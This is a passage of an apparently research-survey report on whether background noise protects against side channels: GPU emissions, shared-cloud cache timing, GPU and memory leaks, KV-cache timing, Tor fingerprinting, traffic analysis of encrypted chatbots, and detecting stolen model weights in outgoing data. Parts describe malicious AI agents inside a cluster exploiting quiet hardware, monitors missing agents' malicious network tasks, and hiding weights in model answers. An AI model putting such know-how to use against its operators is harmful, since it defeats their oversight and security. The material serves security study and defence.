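ModelSpy did not cover models that run on several GPUs at once, which is how companies usually run large language models. Each GPU may then handle different layers, and the GPUs' emissions overlap. Xiao and colleagues recorded recognizable patterns from a GPU running Llama and think their approach could extend to several GPUs, but left this to future work. ModelSpy, CLAIRVOYANCE and Kraken covered only inference (running a finished model), not training.

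The closest tests on data center hardware measure the current in a power supply, not the electromagnetic field across a room. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp attached a sensor to the power supply of a single H200, an NVIDIA GPU built for data centers. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of work. A program could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. It did not recover any model's design or weights.

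Gargiulo and Kulp want to help inspectors check that companies keep to agreements on AI, so their sensor is there with permission. They caution that nobody has yet established whether the results hold for other hardware. Two months later, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used much longer recordings, but again from one H200. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also examines inspection by physical sensors, but it covers only power and leaves electromagnetic emissions to later research.

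There appears to be no public measurement of how well an eavesdropper can read one accelerator's emissions while many others are running. The closest available measurements are again of power. Gupta (2023) monitored the power use of individual servers from a single measuring point on their shared power unit. Wolf, Larson and Thornton measured the power draw of an entire server rack and could clearly identify basic patterns in its load. Both results suggest that running many machines together does not hide everything about their activity. But identifying which network a server runs requires much more information than telling how hard it is working, and electrical wiring carries a much cleaner signal than the air in a machine room.

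Engineers who try to prevent interference between devices know more about how the emissions of many machines add up. *System-Level EMI of an Artificial Router System With Multiple Radiators* (Zhang, Soleiman Meiguni and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock-up of a large internet router. The real router has more than 400 similar radiating parts. If all the parts radiated in step, the peak power of the field would grow with the square of their number. In the real router their waves were randomly out of step, and in the mock-up this made the peak power grow only in proportion to the number of parts. The strength of the field then grows with the square root of that number, as does the total of independent fluctuations in power draw.

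If accelerators behave similarly, 100 of them at the same distance from a sensor produce about 100 times the power of one, so the emissions of any single accelerator are about 20 dB weaker than those of the rest combined. Real machines are at different distances, though, and in open space 100 machines ten meters away contribute only about as much power as one machine a meter away. The clutter in a machine hall may therefore hide a single accelerator well from someone outside but poorly from someone at the next rack, who is usually an insider with easier ways to steal a model.

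The waves can be out of step even when the work is synchronized, because they oscillate billions of times a second and the stages of a training step last far longer. During training, the emissions of the whole hall could strengthen and weaken together while the waves remain out of step. As with synchronized power draw, an outsider might then pick up the rhythm of the job without being able to read any one chip. This is an inference, because the router study measured peak fields and did not test whether information could be extracted from them.

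Other studies describe the interference around servers but don't test which signals it hides. Smith, Henry and colleagues (2002), in *Sources of impulsive EMI in large server farms*, confirmed strong fields close to servers in large installations. Sun (2021), in *Estimating Electromagnetic Emissions from a Site Installation with Multiple Racks*, proposed predicting a data center's total emissions from measurements of a single rack, because simulating all the racks in full detail is not feasible. Engineers may therefore estimate the overall level of clutter in a large facility instead of measuring it.

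The racks may also provide some unplanned protection. Knighten, McLay and colleagues (2004), in *Cabinet shielding inherent in standard equipment racks*, found that ordinary cabinets can block enough radiation above a few hundred megahertz to matter for compliance with emission limits, even though they weren't designed as effective shields. The ModelSpy tests used a desktop computer without a rack. Racks in AI clusters may shield differently from those studied in 2004, but this protection does not depend on the activity of nearby machines. Horvath and colleagues think metal shielding would completely solve the problem of leakage at a distance, and some security standards require deliberate shielding.

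The laboratory results probably overstate what an outsider could read from a data center. The outsider would be farther away, with more metal in between and many similar machines running at once, and the model might be spread across several of them. But an eavesdropper who could leave a sensor in place would have months to average recordings of a finished model. The methods have also improved quickly, from a sensor on the power cable to a working distance of six meters in about four years.

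A company with its own cluster could learn more by measuring one accelerator's emissions while its neighbors are idle and again while they are busy. Some companies may have done this already, but they would have little reason to publish the results.

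## Measurements of neighbor noise in shared clouds

Researchers have published comparisons of how well the same eavesdropping methods work beside idle and busy neighbors on ordinary processors in shared clouds, but no equivalent comparison has been published for accelerators. These methods use timing rather than radio emissions. Programs that share a cache push each other's data out of it, so a program that finds its own data missing can infer that a neighbor was active.

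The concern dates from 2009, when Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues studied Amazon's EC2 service in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*. EC2 rents out virtual machines, several of which can run on one physical server. The researchers found that a customer who spent a few dollars could have a 40 percent chance of landing on the same server as a chosen target. On a shared server, they could measure how busy the cache was and detect bursts of activity from a neighbor, but they knew of no published case of anyone extracting a cryptographic key from another virtual machine. They wanted providers to admit the risk and give customers some control over where their programs run.

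AWS replied in *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (2009) that the leakage tests were run in a carefully controlled laboratory that did not match EC2, and that several factors would make such an attack "significantly more difficult in practice". It did not name the factors, but other customers' activity was presumably one of them.

That argument became harder to defend over the next few years. According to Zhao and colleagues, another team extracted encryption keys on EC2 in 2015, with methods that no longer work on modern clouds. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) described a covert channel that worked between Amazon virtual machines despite noise in their shared cache, and remarked that dedicated servers suddenly looked a lot better. But noise hinders covert channels less than side channels.

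### Google Cloud Run and a quiet machine

Zhao and colleagues found about forty times as much background cache activity on Google's Cloud Run as on a quiet machine, and they also measured how that noise affected eavesdroppers. Before an eavesdropper can watch a portion of the cache, it has to find out which of its own data competes for that portion. The team tested four existing methods for doing this. They made 88,350 attempts with each method on Cloud Run, spread over five days and four periods of the day, and 1,000 with each on a nearly idle laboratory machine.

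| Existing method | Success on the quiet machine | Success on Cloud Run | Success on Cloud Run, 3 to 5 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group testing | 97.0% | 39.4% | 41.4% |
| Group testing, optimized | 98.8% | 56.0% | 57.2% |
| Prime+Scope | 98.5% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Prime+Scope, optimized | 98.2% | 6.9% | 7.6% |

Noise disrupted slow methods most. The first stage of a Prime+Scope search takes about 4.6 milliseconds, and in that time background programs on Cloud Run access the same portion of the cache about 53 times, compared with about once on the quiet machine. Much less noise can defeat a fragile method. Zhao and colleagues point to two other methods whose success rates fell almost to zero when a single memory-intensive program ran alongside them, though it caused only about a tenth as much cache activity as there was on Cloud Run.

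With a success rate of 56 percent, an attacker who fails can try again. But an eavesdropper who doesn't know which portion of the cache matters may have to prepare for all 57,344, which would take the best existing method an estimated 14.6 hours on Cloud Run. The service ends any request after an hour at most, and the victim's program may be gone within minutes. Much of the protection therefore came from the combination of noise and short-lived programs.

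Zhao and colleagues then devised new techniques that cut the 14.6 hours to an average of 2.4 minutes under the same noise. They tested the techniques on their own victim programs on Cloud Run. The attack targeted the new secret number that the victim generates for each digital signature. Someone who learns enough bits of these numbers over several signatures can calculate the signing key. The team found a signal in 47 of 52 trials and made 470 recordings. They recovered a median of 81 percent of the secret bits and an average of 68 percent, and about 3 percent of the recovered bits were wrong. The attack took 19 seconds on average.

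Some conditions favored the team. The victim used an outdated cryptographic library with a known weakness, the spy program was already on the same server, and the team could make the victim produce signatures on request. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the danger to real customers, but strong evidence that the ambient noise on Cloud Run was not enough to stop a skilled eavesdropper.

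Zhao and colleagues report that Amazon, in its 2022 security paper on EC2, explicitly ruled out this type of attack as impractical. They ran their own attack on Google's cloud, however, and argued only that Amazon's and Microsoft's might also be susceptible.

The early-morning figures in the table are close to the overall ones, with no method gaining more than two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Google packs its work onto fewer machines at night, but they could not observe its scheduling directly. If they are right, the noise level depends on how Google saves money, and a new scheduling policy could change it without anyone considering security.

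### Separation instead of noise

Cloud providers' published security claims rest mainly on keeping customers apart. AWS gives most customers their own processor cores. Users of its cheaper virtual machines take turns on a core, and AWS clears the previous customer's traces at each switch. The last-level cache is the main resource customers still share, but a customer who rents a large enough part of a server gets one to themselves.

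Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* describes a way to separate customers in the remaining shared parts. The designers first work out how a processor divides its caches and memory channels among its cores and memory addresses. The software that manages the virtual machines then assigns cores and memory so that no two customers use the same portion of any shared part. A neighbor's activity then no longer affects the timing an eavesdropper measures.

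Microsoft's prototype eliminated every side channel the researchers had identified on one AMD server processor. It slowed programs by less than 2 percent in one configuration and by up to 4 percent in another. These figures are encouraging because Zhao and colleagues had described dividing up a cache as a high-overhead defense. But the researchers had to reverse-engineer the processor first, and Microsoft acknowledges that this does not scale to the many kinds of hardware in a cloud. It is working with chip makers to get the information it needs about future processors.

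The findings of *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) also fit the priority on separation. The paper examines leaks through the page cache, where an operating system keeps recently used file data. Putting tenants in separate containers or virtual machines weakened the timing signal and added noise, but whether an exploitable leak remained depended on whether the tenants still shared cached data.

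The separation between virtual machines can also be incomplete. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, tested a flaw in older Intel processors on Google's and Amazon's clouds, with both companies' permission. On Google's cloud, they read a web server's private key from another virtual machine within hours. On Amazon's, they could tell which other virtual machines were running but could not read customers' data, because Amazon had added another layer of isolation to each customer's memory. Neither company detected the attacks, which ran for weeks.

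Hertogh and colleagues ran their attack only on servers without other customers, to avoid exposing anyone's data. They consider this realistic because such servers have the same configuration as shared ones. But there was no noise from neighbors, so the test does not show whether that noise would have slowed the attack.

A presentation by AWS (2026) describes a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS launched with a mathematical proof that the software isolates virtual machines from one another. Such a proof covers only the properties in its specification, so it does not rule out timing leaks in the hardware unless the specification includes them.

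### Neighbors and the detection of attacks

A busy neighbor can also make an eavesdropper harder to detect. *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)*, by Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues, presents a detector that cloud customers can run without the provider's help. It looks for traces of an attack in the customer's own cache use. Heavy cache use by other tenants can hide those traces or set off false alarms. The detector tries to distinguish attacks from ordinary activity by their regularity, because an attack usually repeats a predictable pattern on specific parts of the cache, while ordinary programs vary more.

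On the team's own server, the detection rate was at least 99.72 percent, with false alarms in at most 0.13 percent of harmless cases. On Fargate, an Amazon service for running containers, detection was at least 98.63 percent and false alarms at most 0.83 percent. Noise from neighbors may explain part of the difference, but the two environments also differed in other ways. Because attacks are rare, the sixfold rise in the upper bound on false alarms matters more than the drop in detection.

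When the detector suspects an attack, it also adds noise to the cache. Daneshmand and colleagues use this noise only briefly, while a slower, more accurate check works to confirm the attack. They expect that attackers with better signal processing could eventually defeat the added noise.

### Shared GPUs and the connections between them

*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes two ways providers can divide a single NVIDIA GPU among several tenants. Multi-Process Service is software that lets several programs run on the GPU at once. Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, splits the chip into partitions with their own computing units and memory. Putting many tenants on one GPU makes better use of expensive hardware, but *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a fundamental trade-off between that efficiency and provable isolation.

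*PAGE404* (2026) demonstrated leaks between MIG partitions through a data-movement mechanism shared by the whole GPU. A spy could tell different kinds of work apart with about 90 percent accuracy and estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. It could also learn something about a tenant that was not using the GPU. The paper does not state how active other tenants were for these headline figures, so they are not evidence that the leak would persist on a busy GPU.

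Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, studied NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs in a server. They tested whether a spy sharing this connection could identify which of 18 programs a victim was running, both on Google Cloud machines and on their own server. Using timing alone, their best score on the Google machines fell from about 97 percent when the victim used two GPUs to 73 percent when it used eight. On their own server, it was between 82 and 83 percent in both cases. The cloud hardware was realistic, but the load may not have been, because each test paired one spy with one victim. The GPUs were also several generations old.

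When the spy and the victim were in separate virtual machines, the timing leak disappeared. The spy could still use the GPU's performance counters, a form of telemetry, to identify which of several animated characters the victim was drawing, with a score of over 88 percent.

Even tenants with their own GPUs usually share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that a spy on one GPU could estimate the length of answers from a language model running on another. They kept unrelated GPU jobs off the machine. The correlation between estimated and true lengths was 0.99 when the researchers fixed the lengths, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could stop by itself. These correlations exclude failed attempts. With the three larger models tested, the attack worked from start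 to finish in six of nine runs.

The spy did much worse when the victim's workload resembled a commercial service's. Requests a second or less apart blurred together, and when the model handled two requests at once, the spy picked out only two answers from sixty requests. It did no better than chance against a production setup of vLLM, a common program for serving language models, whose memory traffic came in bursts. The victim's own work, rather than a neighbor's, provided the masking in these tests, so a company would keep it after moving to a dedicated cluster.

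Extra load on the shared memory had the opposite effect. The spy detected none of thirty periods of activity on an otherwise idle machine, but all thirty when the memory was under load. The load amplified the small delays that the victim's traffic caused. A busy neighbor can strengthen a leak instead of masking it, depending on which part of the machine the two tenants share.

Putting the victim and the spy on different memory controllers, the circuits that manage access to memory, worked far more reliably. The victim's activity delayed the spy's memory readings by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they did not.

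The study with the most realistic load examined shared software. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) tested a vLLM server while real people were using it. vLLM stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. The second answer then arrives sooner, so someone who times the answers can learn whether the server has recently processed a particular text.

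With only the real users' traffic, the difference in response time was 0.78 times the typical variation. When Abu Bakar added two programs that kept sending requests, the ratio fell to 0.21. Four or eight such programs made no further change that the tests could detect.

Irregular traffic masked the leak better than constant traffic. In a later series of tests with only real users present, the stored text gave the faster answer 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This fell to 52.5 percent when added requests overlapped with about 60 percent of the measuring time, but rose to 58.4 percent when they overlapped with nearly all of it. The drop was more closely related to variation in the number of simultaneous requests than to the average number. This fits the theory that an eavesdropper can allow for a steady disturbance but not an unpredictable one.

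An eavesdropper can still repeat the measurement and take the majority result. If the tries were independent, the majority would be right 95 percent of the time after about 15 tries at a success rate of 69.5 percent per try, and after about 1,100 tries at 52.5 percent. The eavesdropper therefore needs about seventy times as many tries on the busy server. Whether that is enough to stop the attack depends on how long the stored text stays in memory and whether the operator notices the repeated requests.

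Abu Bakar warns that tests on quiet systems can overstate how well an attack would work in practice, but does not claim that this effect is a defense. The main test server had only one small GPU. A setup with two GPUs showed a similar drop, but tests with SGLang, another program for serving models, were inconclusive.

The hardware studies also measured covert channels. Song and colleagues achieved 20 bits per second with almost no errors, *PAGE404* reports 8,100, and Zhang and colleagues reached about 70,000. Ignoring errors, sending a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds at the slowest of these speeds. Sending a terabyte of model weights would take more than three and a half years at the fastest, and would only copy them within the same server.

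### One tenant instead of many

In all these experiments, the eavesdropper was another user of the same hardware or software. In 2009, an outsider could rent space on the same machine as a victim for a few dollars. A dedicated cluster doesn't rent space to outsiders, and the noise it loses mainly protected tenants from one another.

Replacing ambient noise with separation improves protection against hostile customers. Ambient noise made eavesdropping slower and less reliable until Zhao and colleagues found better techniques, whereas separate memory controllers removed nearly all of the signal that Song and colleagues were measuring. Giving a customer the whole machine is the crudest kind of separation, but it does not require reverse-engineering a processor. Its main drawback is cost, and Daneshmand and colleagues note that some services, including Fargate, do not offer it.

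Single tenancy can improve detection too. Many attack detectors need the processor's hardware counters, which AWS makes available only to customers with a server to themselves, because on a shared server one tenant could use them to spy on another.

The lost noise matters more when the eavesdropper is already inside the cluster. A program smuggled in by an attacker, or an AI agent running with permission, could end up on the same server as a program that handles keys. If little else is running, the conditions resemble those on the quiet laboratory machine, where even the older methods succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. The operator can keep untrusted code off any hardware that handles secrets. This is easier in a dedicated cluster because one organization decides what runs on every machine, but it still has to choose to separate them.

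A company that is the only tenant of its hardware can still have millions of customers using its models. Their requests run side by side in the same software, so the kind of leak that Abu Bakar studied can remain, as can the noise from other users' requests that helps mask it. The leak exposes customers' prompts, not the model's weights. The company can prevent it by not reusing stored computations between customers, but this makes the service somewhat slower. A cluster that only trains models has no customer requests to create this noise.

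## Studies of whether busy networks hide traffic from outside observers

An eavesdropper on the network does not need an account on the victim's hardware or software. Internet providers, governments and people on the same Wi-Fi network can record encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the contents of each packet, the small unit of data that networks carry, but leaves its size, direction and time of arrival visible. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that web encryption usually adds only a small constant to the length of a message, so an observer can still tell long messages from short ones.

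Ambient noise could blur these patterns in two ways. First, delays on a network vary from moment to moment. This variation, called jitter, depends on how busy the connection is, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2020), and it disturbs any timing that an eavesdropper measures from far away. Second, other users also send traffic, and the more users there are, the more of their traffic will happen to resemble what the eavesdropper is looking for.

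### Jitter and remote timing

Early studies of jitter examined attackers who send requests to a server and time the replies. Brumley and Boneh extracted private keys from a web server this way in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), but only over a local network.

In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (2007; journal version 2009), Crosby, Riedi and Wallach filtered out as much jitter as they could and measured the smallest difference in response time that an attacker could still detect. It was 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and as little as 100 nanoseconds on a local network. The memory delay that Song and colleagues measured between GPUs was 336 nanoseconds, which internet jitter would have hidden even after this filtering.

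*Timeless Timing Attacks* (Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, 2020) showed that network jitter does not always protect a server. Until then, exploiting small timing differences remotely had seemed impractical because it would take too many measurements. The team detected differences of 100 nanoseconds over the internet, 150 to 1,000 times smaller than those Crosby and colleagues had detected. Their method compares two operations that share the same network delay, so the delay cancels out however much it varies.

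Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef later described remote timing as especially challenging on modern systems, because faster processors leave smaller differences to measure and complex systems give less consistent readings. But these obstacles come from the server, and its owner can no longer count on a busy network for protection.

### Recognizing websites through Tor

The longest-running tests of whether jitter and crowds hide traffic come from research on website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper compares a user's encrypted traffic with recordings of known websites. Most of this research concerns Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays. Tor passes traffic through three relays so that no single relay reveals both the user and the website they are visiting. It also packs all data into cells of the same size, but the number and order of cells going in each direction still differ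 from page to page.

Laboratory studies of website fingerprinting reported very high accuracy. In 2014, Juarez and colleagues showed that accuracy fell significantly under more realistic conditions, as Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) recount in *Online Website Fingerprinting*. Real users visit far more websites than the laboratory studies included, use different browsers and networks, and open several tabs at once. Websites also change, so an eavesdropper's recordings go out of date.

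Cherubin and colleagues then ran the first evaluation on real users' traffic. They operated a relay at the far end of Tor's path, where they could see each website's domain name but not who was visiting it, and replaced the names with irreversible codes. In one week of July 2020, they recorded 3.9 million visits to 671,149 websites. Their classifier identified the right website more than 95 percent of the time when it had to recognize 5 popular websites, less than 80 percent with 25, and less than 60 percent with about 100. On a sample that included less popular sites, it missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262 of 307 websites.

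Cherubin and colleagues also tested how well a classifier trained in the laboratory works on real traffic. For the easiest of ten groups of five websites, a classifier trained on automated visits scored 0.03 and one trained on real traffic scored 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right visits without false alarms. They concluded that an eavesdropper probably can't monitor more than a small set of websites in practice.

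Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) dispute this in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. They ran a relay at the user's end of the Tor path, where an eavesdropper would know the user's address. They visited 103 chosen pages from computers in Australia and Canada, and mixed these visits with real traffic from other Tor users, which they did not try to identify. The best classifier was trained on the Australian visits and tested on the Canadian ones, mixed with ten times as many unrelated page loads. It detected 92.2 percent of the Canadian visits, and 95.6 percent of its detections were correct. On a standard laboratory dataset, the same classifier detected 94.0 percent, with 95.1 percent of detections correct, so real background traffic made almost no difference at this ratio.

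Shadbeh and colleagues offer several explanations for the disagreement. Cherubin and colleagues could see only domain names, so their classifier had to learn every page of a website under one label, sometimes from as few as ten examples. They also trained it at one end of Tor's path and used it at the other. The change of position is probably not the main cause, because *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) corrected for it and still found a median score of only 0.35 out of 1. Nobody can rerun the 2022 study to settle the matter, because its data had to stay private.

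The two results are partly compatible. Recognizing any visit to a large website is much harder than recognizing one particular page, which an eavesdropper can learn well by visiting it hundreds of times. Shadbeh and colleagues tested only automated visits to one page at a time. They argue that these tests are enough to show a real threat, but the tests don't show how often the method would work on people who interrupt pages or click around.

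### How large a crowd has to be

The ratio of ten to one favors the eavesdropper, since most people never visit a given page. With a larger set of background traffic to learn from, the classifier caught 90 percent of visits and raised a false alarm on about 0.2 percent of unrelated page loads. Shadbeh and colleagues calculate that about 80 percent of its alarms would be correct at 100 to one. The same error rates give these results for other crowds:

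| Unrelated page loads for each monitored one | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 96% |
| 100 | about 80% |
| 1,000 | about 30% |
| 10,000 | about 4% |

Axelsson described this base-rate effect, which here works against the eavesdropper. Shadbeh and colleagues cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.05 percent by accepting more misses, and the classifier still recognized at least three-quarters of the visits to more than 71 percent of the pages.

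Counting everyone on the network also overstates the protection, because a user can hide only among people whose traffic looks similar. In the first phase of the study, users opened about 1.3 million circuits (paths through Tor) a day at the relay, but only about 1 percent looked enough like page loads to be worth analyzing. Most of the others carried almost no data, and an eavesdropper could discard them just as easily.

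Jitter protected users against only some classifiers. When the team added a random delay of up to 20 milliseconds before each cell, a classifier that relied on timing went from catching 98 percent of visits to 31 percent. The best classifier in the main test, which uses only the order of incoming and outgoing cells, lost about 3 percentage points. Outdated training was a bigger problem for the eavesdropper. After six months without retraining, even the most durable classifier caught 67 percent of visits, down from 96 percent.

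Tor also gained an accidental defense from Conflux, a feature introduced to relieve congestion by splitting a user's traffic between two paths. An eavesdropper at one relay then sees only part of each page load. This lowered the best classifier's score, which combines how many visits it caught with how many of its alarms were correct, from 0.94 to 0.38. But Conflux sends more traffic over the faster path, so a relay with a 128-millisecond speed advantage sees most of it. In a simulation of such a relay, the best classifier caught 88 percent of visits, with false alarms on 0.5 percent of unrelated page loads. Splitting also doesn't protect against someone watching the user's own internet connection, because both paths begin there.

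### Whisper Leak and encrypted chatbots

Chatbots usually send their answers a few words or less at a time so people can start reading at once. Each packet's size then reveals the length of the text inside. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 percent. After the Weiss study appeared in 2024, the internet company Cloudflare started adding random padding to its AI services' answers.

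McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They asked each of 28 language models 100 versions of a question about it, repeating each version 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognize the topic from the sizes and timings of the encrypted answers, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held back from training.

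The researchers scored the classifiers from 0 to 100 percent on how well they found target conversations without false alarms. For 13 of the 28 models, including some from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the best classifier scored at least 98 percent. The best scores were 82 to 84 percent for Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 percent for Amazon's Nova models.

Packet sizes revealed more than timings for most of the models. With Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 percent using sizes alone, while no classifier scored above 64 percent using timings alone. A busy network can delay packets but does not change how much text the server put in them. However, McDonald and Bar Or warn that network noise and more varied traffic might make their results worse outside a controlled test.

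The researchers then estimated the results if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations without any false alarms. For eight of those models, the eavesdropper could catch half. Microsoft's blog post about the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people who ask about sensitive subjects, but cautions that the volume and variety of the test data limit these projections.

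That limit is severe. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 2,340 unrelated conversations per model, a fifth of the total. If just one of these sets off a false alarm, the projection for 10,000 unrelated conversations per target is more than four false alarms per target. For an eavesdropper who catches 10 percent of targets, the projected share of alarms that are correct is then 2.3 percent, compared with 100 percent if the test produced no false alarms. At that catch rate, the projected share for every model is either 100 percent or no more than 4 percent.

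A perfect result in the test therefore doesn't establish that the attack would work perfectly in a large crowd. A true false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 would usually produce no false alarms among 2,340 conversations. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, the same rate would produce two false alarms per target. If an eavesdropper caught a fifth of the targets, only about 9 percent of the conversations flagged would be targets. The unrelated questions in the test were also easy to tell apart from the target. A question about the law on tax evasion probably gets an answer that looks much more like one about money laundering, and the study did not include a crowd of people asking such similar questions.

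An eavesdropper could also benefit from more training data, since the classifiers' accuracy kept improving with it in a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with one model. Watching the same person over many conversations could help too, but the study did not test this.

### Padding and other fixes

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI added a field of random text of varying length to each piece of an answer in August, and Microsoft did the same for models on its Azure cloud in October. Mistral introduced a similar measure in September, and xAI addressed the problem in August. Other providers declined to make changes or did not respond. All the main measurements were made before these fixes.

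The researchers measured three kinds of protection on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that proved unusually hard to protect:

| Protection | Eavesdropper's score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Azure version) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Microsoft says that the padding on Azure reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. The attack still scored 92.9 percent with padding, but target conversations were common in the test. In the main experiment, it scored 93.4 percent against the unpadded Azure version. For that version, the researchers projected that if other conversations outnumbered targets 10,000 to one, only 2.3 percent of alarms would be correct for an eavesdropper who caught a tenth of the targets. A modest amount of engineered noise can therefore be enough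 when targets are hidden among many other conversations, but it is much less useful when there are few.

Some providers had partial protection before anyone told them about the problem. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent several tokens at once, which McDonald and Bar Or think was probably meant to reduce network traffic or screen updates. In simulations, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models. But Alibaba's models averaged 4.4 tokens at a time and the eavesdropper still scored 99 percent against them, so this accidental protection was unreliable.

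### Follow-up studies in 2026

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied more kinds of secret information. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten small public models 100 times, producing 60,000 encrypted conversations. In the main tests, a classifier identified the model 95.7 percent of the time and the kind of request, such as coding or summarizing, 67.4 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 10 and 17 percent of the time, respectively.

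The researchers also recorded encrypted traffic between teams of two to five AI agents and their model. From this traffic, a classifier could identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing about 86 percent of the time. With only one agent's traffic, it was right 67 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organized. With all information about data sizes removed, it was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time, so padding alone would not hide the task.

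The classifier could distinguish a base model from a version trained further in scientific reasoning. An eavesdropper near an AI company might therefore notice that staff had started using a new version of a model, though the eavesdropper could not train the classifier on the company's own recordings of it.

The models in these tests ran on the researchers' own server rather than a busy public service, and the classifier only had to identify which of ten models was involved in each conversation. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 92.2 percent. Rewording the prompts lowered it more, from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. The experiment is a poor guide to surveillance of a public chatbot, but it resembles an isolated deployment in which an eavesdropper already knows roughly what is running.

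### A public crowd or a private cluster

In the studies of Tor and chatbots, the eavesdropper could separate one person's traffic from everyone else's. Other users protected that person only by causing false alarms, so even the large number of users on a public service offers little protection to someone the eavesdropper already suspects. For example, millions of other users would do little to stop a government from learning whether one particular journalist is asking about a protest.

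The staff of an AI company with its own cluster are in a similar position. There may be only a few hundred of them, and an eavesdropper who finds their connection knows that much of the traffic concerns valuable work. If one conversation in ten interests the eavesdropper, even a classifier with the error rates in the crowd table would be right most of the time. The staff's work may also be more uniform than the public's, which makes topics harder to distinguish. Pouryousef and colleagues found that their classifier most often confused coding with mathematical reasoning, because the answers had similar timing.

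An eavesdropper first has to reach the traffic. Requests to a public chatbot cross Wi-Fi networks and internet providers that neither the user nor the company controls, but requests within an isolated cluster can stay inside the building. An outsider also cannot time the replies of a server that accepts no outside requests, so the method of Van Goethem and colleagues would not work there. An isolated cluster has less background traffic to hide its requests, but outsiders' lack of access probably more than makes up for that.

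The advantage shrinks when the cluster has outside connections. Staff who work from home send their requests over the public internet, and a link between training sites could expose the regular traffic pattern of a training run. None of these traffic studies measured a training run or extracted a model's weights.

As with shared hardware, an attacker already inside the cluster benefits from the low noise. Crosby and colleagues' filters could resolve timing differences at least 150 times smaller on a local network than across the internet. A malicious program or AI agent could also watch traffic that no outsider can see, with little traffic from other users mixed in.

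A single operator can replace missing ambient noise with engineered noise more easily than a public service can. McDonald and Bar Or consider sending packets of uniform size at a constant rate to be strong protection, but note that it uses more bandwidth and adds delay. For a few hundred people exchanging text with a model, the extra bandwidth would be small compared with the cluster's other traffic. The operator could also send each answer whole instead of piece by piece. Padding the traffic of a training run would take far more bandwidth, because the links already carry enormous amounts of data.

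Traffic patterns can also help the operator notice misbehaving AI agents, but *ANT* (2026) tests 13 existing methods on recordings of agents' network traffic and reports that they often missed malicious tasks that resembled harmless ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that such analysis cannot tie traffic to a particular program or user. The operator of a dedicated cluster can get this information from the machines, so padding that hides traffic patterns from outsiders does not necessarily hide the activity from the operator.

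## Experiments on detecting and limiting stolen weights in outgoing data

A company that sells access to a model has to send data out all day. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write that AI providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centers. A thief who controls a server could try to hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers. This would add no traffic, so counting traffic would not reveal it and the square-root law would not limit it.

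Unlike most companies looking for stolen data, the operator can work out what the model's answers should have been. It owns the model, so it can rerun the same prompt on a machine it trusts and compare the results. But two runs of the same model can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, and a thief can hide stolen data in those differences.

### Why honest runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random choices all derive from a starting number called the seed, so the same prompt, model and seed should always produce the same answer, but in practice they often don't.

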